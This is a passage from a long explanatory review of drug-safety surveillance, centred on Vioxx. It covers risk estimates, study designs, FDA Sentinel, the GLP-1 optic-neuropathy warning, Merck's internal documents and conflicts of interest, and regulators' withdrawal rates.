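The last background rate comes from the trials that Jüni's team pooled, as summarised in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Tips from Other Journals*. It is probably too low for ordinary patients, who were older and sicker than those in trials. The Kaiser rate is probably also somewhat low, because Vioxx users were older than most people taking NSAIDs.

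Graham had produced a much smaller number a few months earlier. His FDA memo, according to a news summary carried by PNHP, a campaign group of American doctors, estimated 27,785 more heart attacks and sudden deaths than if the same patients had taken celecoxib. The estimate covered 92.8 million prescriptions from 1999 to 2003. In his *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* to a Senate committee, he called this figure "an extremely conservative estimate".

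The published range varies only the background rate, so it is much narrower than the real uncertainty. A total in the tens of thousands is still the most plausible, given that APPROVe found a doubled risk at the standard dose in fairly healthy people. The number of deaths is harder to estimate. The paper cited a national figure of 44% for the share of such events that are fatal, but the share in the Kaiser study itself was 27%.

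### Two answers from the same UK records

More than 20 years later, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, by Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, examined how soon British records could have revealed the harm. The study used the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a database of general practitioners' records, and included only people who had been prescribed Vioxx at least once. Of these, 3,218 had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure by the time of the withdrawal.

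In the nested case-control analysis, the researchers matched these cases with 10,745 controls. People who had received a prescription in the previous three months had 1.18 times the risk of those whose last prescription was more than six months earlier (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.29). In the case-crossover analysis, the researchers compared each patient's use in the three months before the event with use in up to four earlier three-month periods, leaving a three-month gap in between. This gave a ratio of 1.83 (1.53 to 2.18).

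The team then repeated both analyses as if one, two, three, four and five years had passed since the launch. The case-crossover design gave a significant result after two years, with a relative risk of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25). The case-control design needed three years, when its estimate was 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81). Its estimate after two years was almost the same, 1.48, but the interval was wider and included 1 (0.95 to 2.32).

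The UK study found no difference between doses, with a relative risk of 1.19 below 25 mg a day and 1.17 at 25 mg or above. This conflicts less with the American studies than it seems to, because those studies counted only doses above 25 mg as high, whereas the UK study's upper group included everyone taking 25 mg, a standard dose.

### Does rising use inflate the result?

The case-crossover design can make a harmless new drug look dangerous if its use is growing. Suppose 10% of the people who will later have heart attacks are taking such a drug during the earlier period, and 20% are taking it by the time of their heart attacks because it has become more popular. The odds ratio is (0.2 ÷ 0.8) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or 2.25.

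Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use inflates the estimate, and that falling use after the 2002 label change may have lowered it. The way patients were selected probably inflated it further. Every patient had received a first prescription before their heart attack or stroke, but the earlier periods could date from before that prescription, when the patient could not have been taking the drug. This effect should be strongest in the first two years after launch, when many patients had only recently started the drug, and the estimate for those years was very high, at 3.94.

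The controls allow a rough check on the size of the problem. Cases were taking Vioxx in 41.9% of the periods just before the event and 29.1% of the earlier ones, an odds ratio of about 1.76 before any matching or adjustment. On the matched dates, 37.5% of controls were taking it. If controls had earlier used it as often as cases did, their use rose from 29.1% to 37.5% without any heart attack or stroke to explain the increase. That rise gives an odds ratio of 1.46. Dividing 1.76 by 1.46 leaves 1.2, close to the case-control result.

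This suggests that rising use could account for most of the gap between the two designs, but it does not correct the published 1.83. The controls' earlier use is an assumption, and the published model adjusted for age, which absorbs part of any steady trend because patients age as the calendar advances. The result with one-month periods also supports this explanation. These periods lie closer together, so use had less time to grow between them, and the relative risk fell to 1.46. The researchers offer other explanations for that fall, including missing data on drugs taken in hospital.

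A case-time-control study corrects for this problem by measuring the trend in people who did not have the harm and dividing it out. According to Moslemzadeh and colleagues, a Danish team using this design in 2025 found it could have linked Vioxx to heart attacks after 1.5 years, compared with 3.5 years for a cohort study. The argument that the harm could have been detected early therefore doesn't depend on the British case-crossover result, but the figure of 3.94 is a poor guide to how dangerous the drug was.

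### Searching without knowing the answer

Unlike a regulator screening new drugs, Moslemzadeh's team had the benefit of hindsight, as Patadia and colleagues did, and could also choose designs that suited the drug and the harm.

Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, measured how well a broader search works. They used CPRD's newer database and the self-controlled case series, a relative of the case-crossover design that compares how often a harm occurs while a person is taking a drug with how often it occurs while the same person is not. They tested seven antibiotics against 30 harms. Of the drug-harm pairs they chose, 104 had the harm listed on the drug's label, and 58 had a harm that was on no label in that class of antibiotics. Among pairs with enough data, the method flagged 57% of the listed harms and wrongly flagged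 23% of the others. Fewer than half the pairs had enough data, although the study included more than 150,000 patients taking the antibiotics.

If a regulator screened 1,000 pairs this way and 50 were real harms, it would find about 28 of them and raise about 220 false alarms, so only about one signal in nine would be real. Comparing each drug with amoxicillin, another antibiotic, cut false alarms to 11% of the unlisted pairs, but the method then found only 18% of the listed harms.

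The method flagged five pairs of drug and harm in records from 1997 and 1998, before the drug's label listed the harm. They included clarithromycin and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and azithromycin and pneumonia. The azithromycin pair may have appeared because doctors gave the antibiotic for the first symptoms of a chest infection.

### Sentinel

The FDA's own system for these studies is Sentinel, which grew out of the 2007 law. A pilot began in 2009 and the full system in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but store them in a common format. The FDA sends each one the same program and receives summary results, so patients' files stay where they are. The system covers very large numbers of people and shows how many took a drug. But insurance claims seldom record smoking, weight or medicines bought without a prescription.

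The FDA has used Sentinel's results both to change safety information and to leave it unchanged. In 2013 it added information to the label of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq after the pilot found about 1.5 extra cases of a bowel obstruction per 100,000 first doses. In 2012, the agency used the pilot to investigate a surge in reports of bleeding with dabigatran, a new anticoagulant. The pilot found that bleeding was no more common than with warfarin, the older drug, and the FDA left its advice unchanged. That quick comparison adjusted little for differences between patients. A more careful FDA study of Medicare records in 2014 found fewer strokes and brain bleeds on dabigatran but more bleeding in the stomach and bowel.

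The FDA does not always follow Sentinel's findings. A Sentinel study of the asthma drug montelukast found no increase in hospital treatment for depression or self-harm compared with inhaled steroids. The agency still gave the drug a boxed warning in 2020, because of case reports and because patients with mild hay fever had other options.

### GLP-1 drugs and sudden loss of vision

More recently, a safety signal from a single hospital led to a label change for an entire class of drugs, the GLP-1 drugs. These drugs, such as semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy), imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite, and millions of people take them for diabetes or obesity. The suspected harm is non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), in which the optic nerve loses part of its blood supply. NAION causes sudden, painless loss of vision in one eye, which is sometimes permanent.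 The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) gives its usual incidence in people over 50 as 2.3 to 10.2 cases per 100,000 person-years.

In July 2024 Hathaway and colleagues published a cohort study of patients who had seen specialists in eye and nerve disease at one American academic centre. *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (Pharmacy Times, 2026) reports that patients with diabetes had 4.28 times the risk of NAION on semaglutide as on other treatments (confidence interval 1.62 to 11.29). For overweight patients the figure was 7.64 (2.21 to 26.36). The intervals are wide because there were few cases. The patients had also already been referred to these specialists, so they were a poor sample of people taking the drug.

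Larger studies found a smaller effect. In June 2025 the EMA's safety committee, PRAC, concluded that NAION was a very rare side effect of semaglutide, affecting up to one user in 10,000. It judged that the drug roughly doubled the risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, or about one extra case per 10,000 person-years of treatment. The committee recommended adding NAION to the product information.

The FDA also pooled 126 randomised trials with 134,253 patients and found only 15 probable cases, 10 on GLP-1 drugs and 5 on placebo. The rates were 6.4 and 3.8 per 100,000 person-years, a ratio of about 1.7, but with so few cases a simple calculation gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5. The trials were more than large enough to show the drugs' benefits, but too small to settle whether the drugs raise the risk of such a rare harm.

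The agency then used Sentinel to compare adults with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug between 2019 and 2024 with those who started one of two other kinds of diabetes drug.

| Comparator | Cases per 100,000 person-years on comparator | Relative risk on GLP-1 drugs (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SGLT-2 inhibitors | 31 | 1.19 (0.91 to 1.54) |
| DPP-4 inhibitors | 26 | 1.43 (1.02 to 2.01) |

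The rate on GLP-1 drugs was 30 to 32 cases per 100,000 person-years. (The Medical Letter gives these figures as numbers of events, but so few events could not produce such narrow confidence intervals.) Only one result is statistically significant, but the two are consistent, since each estimate lies within the other's interval. Both are compatible with an increase in risk of about a quarter to a half. The drugs cause about 9 extra cases per 100,000 person-years if the true relative risk is 1.43, which is close to PRAC's figure, and about 5 if it is 1.19.

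Other evidence was mixed. Pharmacy Times reports that the FDA said the more rigorous published studies consistently found a higher risk of NAION with GLP-1 drugs than with either comparator. Sentinel had found no significant difference from one of those comparators, SGLT-2 inhibitors. A review of animal data found no mechanism. Spontaneous reports were hard to interpret because diabetes, high blood pressure and sleep apnoea are risk factors for NAION and are also common among people who take GLP-1 drugs.

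On 9 November 2026, 28 months after the hospital study, the FDA ordered the makers of all GLP-1 drugs to add a warning about a "potential increased risk". The order covers semaglutide, tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound), which also acts on a second hormone, and orforglipron, which the agency had approved only that year. The agency chose an ordinary warning rather than a boxed one. It advised that doctors should tell patients to report sudden changes in vision at once, and should consider stopping the drug if NAION develops, unless its benefits clearly outweigh the risk. This modest response fits the uncertain evidence. NAION is serious but very rare, and some of these drugs reduce the risk of heart attack, stroke and kidney failure, so a restriction that kept patients from taking them could easily have done more harm than good.

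## Company documents and conflicts of interest

People who sued Merck over Vioxx obtained many of the company's internal emails, memos and analyses, because American courts require defendants to hand over relevant documents before trial. Some became public as exhibits. These documents are the best evidence of what Merck's staff knew about the drug's dangers and when they told the FDA, which can't be learned from clinical trial results or patient records.

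### How the documents reached researchers

The public documents are a selected sample. Lawyers asked for papers that might prove Merck had failed to warn patients. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010), companies can keep much of what they hand over confidential as trade secrets, and only a small fraction becomes public. Researchers then chose which documents to use. *Bad seed?* (2008), an article for members of research ethics boards, describes how Kevin Hill and his colleagues searched a database of about a million Merck documents for terms such as "seeding trial" and "marketing". They read the roughly 2,000 results and judged about 100 relevant.

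A sample chosen this way can prove that a particular event happened, such as a statistician reporting a result on a certain date, but it is a poor guide to how often such events happened or what employees who left no memo thought.

Most of the researchers had also worked for the plaintiffs. Hill, Joseph Ross, David Egilman and Harlan Krumholz, who wrote one paper on ghostwriting and another on the ADVANTAGE trial, had all been paid consultants to the plaintiffs' lawyers. Richard Kronmal, who wrote a study of deaths in Merck's Alzheimer's trials with Bruce Psaty, had been one too. Psaty took no part in the litigation. A spokesman for Merck's legal team dismissed the authors as "people in the pay of trial lawyers", according to Terrell Hogan's *Maker of Vioxx Is Accused of Deception*, a news report republished by a law firm. Their pay is a good reason to check their work, which others could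 do because the documents they used were public.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

The most serious findings concern three trials that tested whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares Merck's internal death counts with those it gave the FDA. The paper focuses on protocol 091, a one-year trial in 692 people who probably had the disease, and protocol 078, a longer trial in 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment.

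In April 2001 a Merck statistician pooled the two trials by intention to treat, which counts each death in the patient's assigned group even if the patient had stopped taking the tablets. By this count, deaths were about three times as common in the Vioxx group as in the placebo group. In its safety report to the FDA that July, Merck counted deaths differently and concluded that they did not point to a specific increased risk. The table gives both counts and Kronmal's later analysis of the complete data.

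| Analysis | Protocol 091 (Vioxx, placebo) | Protocol 078 (Vioxx, placebo) | Both trials (Vioxx, placebo) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 13, 3 | 21, 9 | 34, 12 | 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14, 8 | 15, 9 | 29, 17 | About 1.7 (0.95 to 3.1), calculated from the counts |
| Kronmal's analysis to the end of both trials | – | – | 57, 29 | 2.13 (1.36 to 3.33) |

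Psaty and Kronmal attribute the smaller difference in the July report to the FDA mainly to its leaving out patients who had stopped treatment. That explains protocol 078, where the report omitted deaths more than 14 days after the last dose. The internal analysis counted six more deaths on Vioxx than the report did, and the same number on placebo. But it does not explain protocol 091, where the report covered three months after the trial ended and the internal analysis covered only 14 days. The longer period added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. In the report, Merck therefore used a shorter period for protocol 078 and a longer one for protocol 091, and both choices reduced the difference in deaths between Vioxx and placebo. We cannot tell from the counts alone whether anyone chose the periods for that reason.

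On 5 December 2001, the FDA wrote to Merck about a statistically significant excess of deaths in protocol 091 (P = 0.026) and asked whether the trials' safety board and ethics boards knew. Merck answered that protocol 078 had no safety board and that it had not told the ethics boards, because it saw no safety issue. It called the differences small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations".

That answer is hard to defend because, a month earlier, Merck staff had circulated slides for an internal meeting with pooled data from all three Alzheimer's trials. Deaths were 2.56 times as common on Vioxx by intention to treat (P = 0.001) and 2.43 times as common when counting only patients on treatment (P = 0.015).

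Merck did not give the FDA the intention-to-treat data until 2003, and then without detailed analysis or comment. Protocol 078 continued for about two more years. In 2002 its participants consented again, to an extension, though the ethics boards had not received the pooled result. During the additional time, 20 more people died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal believe an independent safety board would have stopped the trial early, partly because more people on Vioxx were also developing Alzheimer's disease.

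The two-year delay in sending the FDA this analysis is well documented, but it is much less certain that sending it sooner would have led to an earlier warning or withdrawal. The agency already knew of a significant excess of deaths in one trial, and the deaths were not clearly due to heart attacks. Kronmal attributed 21 deaths on Vioxx and 6 on placebo to heart disease, but in the same trials, confirmed clotting events were about equally common in both groups.

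According to American Medical News (2008), Merck said the accusations are "false, misleading or lack context" and that it had provided complete mortality data. Since Psaty and Kronmal agree that the FDA received the data in 2003, the dispute is mainly about timing. Merck's scientists also reported many of the deaths in print. Their 2005 paper on protocol 078, published after Vioxx was withdrawn from the market, listed 41 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 20 among those on placebo, but it gave no statistical test and described the drug as "generally well tolerated".

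### Ghostwritten papers

In the same April 2008 issue of *JAMA*, Ross and colleagues published *Guest authorship and ghostwriting in publications related to rofecoxib*, based on about 250 documents. They found that Merck employees often prepared the manuscripts of trial reports, sometimes with a medical publishing company, and then recruited academics who appeared as first or second author. For review articles, Merck's marketing staff planned the papers, hired companies to write them and offered academics a fee to sign them. Of 24 published trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's funding, but only 36 of 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or any payment to the author.

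Jeffrey Lisse, an academic and the first author of the published report of the ADVANTAGE trial, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the first draft of the report and sent it to him for editing. McHenry reports that the paper left out some of the deaths in the trial. Asked about one of them, Lisse said he had relied on the cardiovascular data Merck presented to him.

A critic in The Rheumatologist, a magazine for members of the American College of Rheumatology, searched the same documents and confirmed some of the ghostwriting but also found errors. For one review article that Ross and colleagues had implicated, the only document naming its author was a grant application that an unrelated person had sent to another company and that cited the author's work. Ross and colleagues had not asked the people named in their *JAMA* paper for a response, and several of those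 people called its conclusions wrong or unfair.

The ghostwriting is well established, though Ross and colleagues probably overstated its extent. They did not test whether the ghostwritten papers affected what doctors prescribed or understated the drug's risks more than other papers did. Any claim that the ghostwriting affected the timing of the label change or the withdrawal is an inference.

### ADVANTAGE

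The ADVANTAGE trial, which began in 1999, compared Vioxx with naproxen in more than 5,500 people with osteoarthritis at 600 sites. After three months, 5.9% of patients on Vioxx and 8.1% of those on naproxen had stopped taking their drug. Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, concluded that Merck's marketing division had designed it as a seeding trial, which is a trial run mainly to get doctors used to prescribing a drug. They also concluded that the division had handled the data and had hidden the trial's purpose from patients, investigators and ethics boards.

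A form nominating Merck employees for a marketing award said one of the trial's objectives was to let key doctors try the product, "to accelerate uptake of Vioxx". Merck's head of research called the trial "intellectually redundant". Another employee wrote that it might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents". NEJM Clinician reports that after Vioxx was approved, Merck tracked how often the participating doctors prescribed it and a competing drug.

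Jonathan Edelman, a Merck scientist, disputed each point in *Bad seed?* He said that a medical and scientific department had designed the trial, and that the award form praised marketing staff for using research. According to him, the employee who wrote of a seeding study worked in public affairs and did not understand the term. He also said the research head had been criticising the trial's cardiovascular results, not its purpose, though "intellectually redundant" would be an odd way to describe results. His best argument was that VIGOR counted ulcers and bleeds, while ADVANTAGE tested how well patients in ordinary practices tolerated the two drugs, a question Merck thought was still unsettled in 1998.

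Hill himself considered the science sound, though inferior to VIGOR's. In the editorial *Seeding Trials*, Sox and Rennie (2008) asked whether a trial that addresses an important open question is bad if its motive is commercial. They suggested doctors focus less on intent and more on whether earlier trials had already answered the question. But they objected to the deception, because patients and ethics boards cannot refuse a marketing exercise if they think it is research. Their journal's editors had published ADVANTAGE in 2003 without knowing its purpose.

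The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Merck faces another round of criticism* (2008) reports that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, not the plaintiffs, funded Hill's study. The study is good evidence about Merck's motives, but it has little bearing on how long the heart risk went unrecognised. The trial's doctors also cannot account for much of the drug's success, since American pharmacies dispensed more than 100 million prescriptions.

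### The warning letter and pressure on critics

The FDA had publicly challenged Merck's account of the heart risk years before the company's internal documents came out in court. On 17 September 2001, it sent Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, a warning letter about the promotion of Vioxx. *Blockbuster Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Withdrawn From Market* (Worst Pills, Best Pills News, 2004) quotes the letter's main charge, that Merck's campaign "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of the VIGOR trial. The agency objected to statements made in audio conferences for doctors, in a press release, and by sales representatives at medical meetings.

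Merck had been telling doctors that naproxen's protective effect explained the VIGOR trial's results. In a letter, the FDA replied that no adequate, well-controlled study supported this and that "the situation is not at all clear", as quoted in California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads*. The agency told Merck to stop the misleading promotion and write to the health professionals who had seen it. In the same letter, the FDA criticised Merck for playing down the risk of bleeding when patients took Vioxx with warfarin.

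The FDA therefore rejected Merck's confident claim that naproxen explained the difference in heart attacks in VIGOR, seven months before those heart attacks appeared on the label. Senator Charles Grassley, whose committee held a hearing in November 2004, blamed both Merck and the FDA for the 22 months between the agency's receipt of the results and the label change. In the hearing's official record, the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), he accuses Merck of marketing the drug aggressively while few doctors or patients knew of the risk, and says the FDA seemed to have let Merck manipulate it over the label. Gilmartin told PBS that Merck had submitted the data and that the eventual label listed chance, a benefit from naproxen and harm from Vioxx as possible explanations. Neither account shows how much of the delay came from Merck's bargaining and how much from slow work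 at the FDA.

Merck also pressured academics who questioned the drug. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that the company approached some of them through their deans and department heads, often hinting that their institutions could lose funding. National Public Radio reported in 2005 that James Fries, a Stanford professor, had written to Gilmartin in January 2001 to complain that a Merck executive had called him about a colleague's critical lectures on Vioxx. Fries wrote that researchers at other universities had described similar calls. The colleague, Gurkipal Singh, testified at Grassley's hearing.

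Such calls may have discouraged others from publishing or lecturing, though nobody can count how many. The main criticisms became public despite the pressure. The FDA discussed VIGOR openly in February 2001, and that August Mukherjee and colleagues called for a heart trial.

### David Graham and the FDA's managers

At the FDA, the Office of New Drugs approved medicines and decided what warnings they should carry afterwards. The Office of Drug Safety studied harms but could only advise. Graham, who worked there, told the Senate that this arrangement was an inherent conflict of interest, because officials who have approved a drug are reluctant to find that it is dangerous. Grassley agreed and suggested an independent safety office.

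Graham's main example was his own study of Kaiser Permanente patients. In August 2004 he planned to present it at a conference in France, concluding that doctors should not prescribe high doses of Vioxx. He testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting. The head of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an email that he change it because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against high doses. In September, eight days before the withdrawal, a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Graham said managers had also not yet cleared his full paper for publication, although a journal had accepted it.

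The FDA rejected this account. Steven Galson, acting director of its drug centre, called Grassley's accusations "baloney", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. He said that Graham's study was going through the same review as any other research on a major safety issue, and that Graham had changed his conclusion "on his own". HealthDay (2004) reported that FDA officials defended their record on drug safety at the hearing. In October, before the hearing, FDA managers had made anonymous calls to a group that protects whistleblowers to try to discredit Graham, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

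The managers had scientific grounds for caution, because the estimate for high doses rested on only 10 cases. But the reason given in the email, as Graham described it, was that his conclusion should match the agency's existing policy. One would expect this if the office's earlier decisions were influencing its view of new evidence.

Even so, the resistance to this study could have delayed action by only a few weeks. Graham's team finished its main analysis in early August 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September. If the FDA's structure delayed action by years, it must have done so earlier, while the agency was negotiating the label. Graham's testimony contains much less direct evidence about that period.

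Graham also objected to the FDA's standard of proof. Before approving a drug, the agency usually wants results that would be unlikely if the drug did not work. Graham argued that after approval it treated a drug as safe until someone proved otherwise with 95% certainty. He compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella when there is an 80% chance of rain. The comparison is loose, since a P value of 0.05 does not mean a 95% chance that a drug is harmful. But he was right that the same statistical threshold that protects patients from ineffective drugs makes it harder to act against harmful ones.

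Industry fees were another possible conflict of interest. By 2004 they paid for roughly half of the FDA's reviews of new drugs, which could lead the agency to depend on the industry and see it as a client, as Graham said it did. The fees do not directly reward approval, because a company owes them whether or not the FDA approves its product. Neither Graham nor Grassley blamed the fees for the delay over the Vioxx label.

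### The advisory panel of February 2005

In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 outside advisers whether three COX-2 inhibitors should be on sale: celecoxib, valdecoxib (Pfizer's Bextra) and Vioxx, which Merck was considering returning to the market. A week later *The New York Times* reported that ten of the advisers had consulted for the drugs' makers in recent years. The table gives the votes for and against sale.

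| Drug | All 32 advisers | The ten with ties | The other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | 17 to 15 | 9 to 1 | 8 to 14 |
| Valdecoxib | 17 to 13, with 2 abstentions | 9 to 1 | 8 to 12, with 2 abstentions |

Without the votes of the ten advisers who had industry ties, the panel would have opposed both rofecoxib and valdecoxib. The panel backed celecoxib by 31 to 1, so excluding those ten votes would not have changed that result.

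If financial ties had nothing to do with the Vioxx votes, a split this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This does not prove that consulting fees changed anyone's mind, because companies hire specialists who treat many patients with arthritis, and such doctors may value another painkiller more than a statistician or a cardiologist does. Companies may also prefer consultants who already like their products.

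The FDA does not have to follow its advisers' votes. In April 2005 it asked Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib, partly because of severe skin reactions, and Vioxx never returned to the market. Even if the ties influenced the votes, the votes did not lead to lasting sales of either drug.

### Merck's defence and the settlements

Merck denied wrongdoing throughout. In a company letter, *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that Merck had developed or marketed the drug improperly "simply false" and wrote that its marketing had given accurate and balanced information about risks and benefits. In its 2001 warning letter, the FDA had reached the opposite conclusion about part of that marketing.

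A fuller defence came from an inquiry that Merck's board commissioned in December 2004. John Martin, a former federal judge, led it and published his report in September 2006. He concluded that Merck's executives had acted in good faith and had reasonably believed that naproxen explained the VIGOR results. His team could interview employees and read confidential papers, so it had a broader view than researchers who relied on court exhibits. But Merck paid for the inquiry, reportedly about $21 million, so Martin's report has the same weakness as the work of the plaintiffs' consultants. His finding of good faith also doesn't rule out poor decisions, because people can fail to test a convenient explanation that they sincerely believe.

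The courts did not settle the question either. Merck won most of the cases that reached juries, and in November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to resolve most of the remaining American injury claims, without admitting fault. Claimants had to document that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke, had received at least 30 tablets, and had used the drug shortly before the event. These rules determined who would be paid, but did not establish that Vioxx had caused any particular person's injury or that Merck had hidden the risk.

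In 2011 Merck agreed to pay a criminal fine of about $321 million and a civil settlement of $628 million over Vioxx. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) links these payments in part to a failure to inform the FDA and doctors about serious harms. This is misleading about the crime, because Merck pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use in 2002, not to concealing heart attacks. The civil settlement did cover allegations that sales representatives had misled doctors about the heart risk, but Merck did not admit them.

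### Conflicts of interest and other drugs

Studies of other medicines suggest that the Vioxx documents reveal a wider problem, of which selective publication is the best-measured part. McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias in medical research*, found examples involving about 50 drugs and other treatments. In one comparison, researchers matched antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with the published literature. Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive.

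Financial ties are also associated with favourable opinions. After a 2007 analysis linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks, Amy Wang and colleagues examined about 200 articles about the drug and checked their authors' financial ties. Authors who thought the drug was safe for the heart were more than three times as likely to have ties to makers of diabetes drugs as those who thought it was dangerous. Dunn, Coiera and colleagues (2016), in *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, report that 23% of the articles whose authors had ties did not disclose them.

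Dunn and colleagues suggest that this support may have delayed the drug's withdrawal in several countries, but the study did not measure delay. The authors with ties weren't necessarily wrong, since the later re-examination of the RECORD trial was fairly reassuring about the drug. With disclosure, readers would have known about a possible bias but not how to correct for it. Ignoring everyone with ties isn't practical either, because industry at least partly funds nearly half of clinical trials.

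People who report harms can also face threats and lawsuits. Bennett and colleagues studied 18 clinicians who had published early reports of very serious harms from 15 drugs, including Vioxx, and one device. Eleven described personal or professional repercussions. Five said that company executives had threatened them, three faced lawsuits or threats of lawsuits, and one lost an academic post. The FDA turned down requests from five clinicians to present their findings to its advisory committees. One investigator in a study linking phenylpropanolamine, a decongestant and diet drug, to strokes was so worried about being sued that he told the FDA his results orally instead of in writing.

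These proportions may not apply to clinicians in general. Bennett's team found its cases through its own network of researchers and chose products with very large sales and many injuries, for which companies had the most to lose. Much of the evidence also comes from the clinicians' own accounts.

The study offers little evidence that intimidation slowed regulators once a report was public. Its abstract gives a median of 7.5 years from the first report to a boxed warning, but its detailed results contradict this. Of 13 new warnings, six came in the same year as the first published report and only one took as long as three years. If threats caused delays, they probably did so before publication, by discouraging clinicians from investigating or reporting a harm. The study cannot measure those delays because it starts with published reports.

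## How often and how fast regulators act

Vioxx was on sale in the United States for 64 months. Whether that was unusually long depends on what happens to other drugs, and several teams have measured how often and how soon regulators act after approval.

### What the counts found

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, they counted 123 safety events affecting 71 of the products (32%), according to their abstract, reproduced in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. The events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications (public notices about a risk) and three withdrawals. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, according to Healio (2017).

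Withdrawals were a little more common in Canada. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, found that 22 of the 528 drugs approved there from 1990 to 2009 had left the market by October 2013, after a median of 1,271 days (three and a half years). Half of the 22 had never carried a serious safety warning. Vioxx lasted 1,802 days in Canada, which was not unusually long (the interquartile range was 706 to 2,876 days). But its 895 days between warning and withdrawal were the third longest among the 11 drugs that had a warning first, for which the median was 329 days.

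Studies that count milder actions report much higher figures. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on indirect evidence of benefit such as tumour shrinkage. Safety actions later affected 36 of them, the first after a median of 2.2 years. But 33 of the 36 received ordinary new warnings, which Downing's team did not count. Only six received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons.

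How often regulators appear to act depends on which actions are counted. In *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied 214 American drugs for rare diseases and found that 69.2% had some safety-related label change. The share fell to 14.5% when they counted only boxed warnings, suspensions and withdrawals, and most of those cases were revisions to existing boxed warnings. Eight drugs (3.7%) received a new boxed warning, and none was withdrawn.

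| Study | Drugs | Actions counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 US drugs, approved 2001–2010 | Boxed warnings, safety communications, withdrawals | 32% |
| Lexchin | 528 Canadian drugs, approved 1990–2009 | Withdrawals | 4.2% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 US cancer drugs, approved early 2011–2020 | As for Downing, plus ordinary warnings | 69.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | 214 US drugs for rare diseases, approved 1999–2018 | Any safety-related label change, suspension or withdrawal | 69.2% |

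*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that case reports were the best evidence available before the withdrawal for 71% of the products. Only 7% had evidence from a randomised trial or a systematic review, as Vioxx did. Case reports have become less dominant. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn products launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008, though the last group had only 26 products. Case reports still matter for milder actions. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* (Montané and Santesmases, 2023) traced 33% of 92 alerts to spontaneous reports alone and 17% to clinical trials alone.

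Onakpoya and colleagues found a median gap of six years between the first published report of a harm and the first withdrawal, or three years for products launched after 1960. Part of that improvement is an artefact of the search ending in 2014. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the study only if a country had withdrawn it within about nine years, so the slowest cases among recent drugs are missing. Withdrawal did not follow the first report any faster when that report came sooner after launch. Regulators also differed, with 39% of the products withdrawn in only one country, though some of them were probably sold in few others.

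### What the counts cannot show

A regulator may have a low withdrawal rate because it approves few dangerous drugs or because it fails to find the ones it has approved. Suppose 10% of the drugs one regulator approves are too dangerous to stay on sale, and it finds and withdraws 30% of those, which is 3% of all the drugs it approved. If 4% of another regulator's approved drugs are too dangerous and it finds and withdraws 75% of those, it also withdraws 3%. But the first regulator has left seven dangerous drugs on the market for every hundred it approved, and the second has left one.

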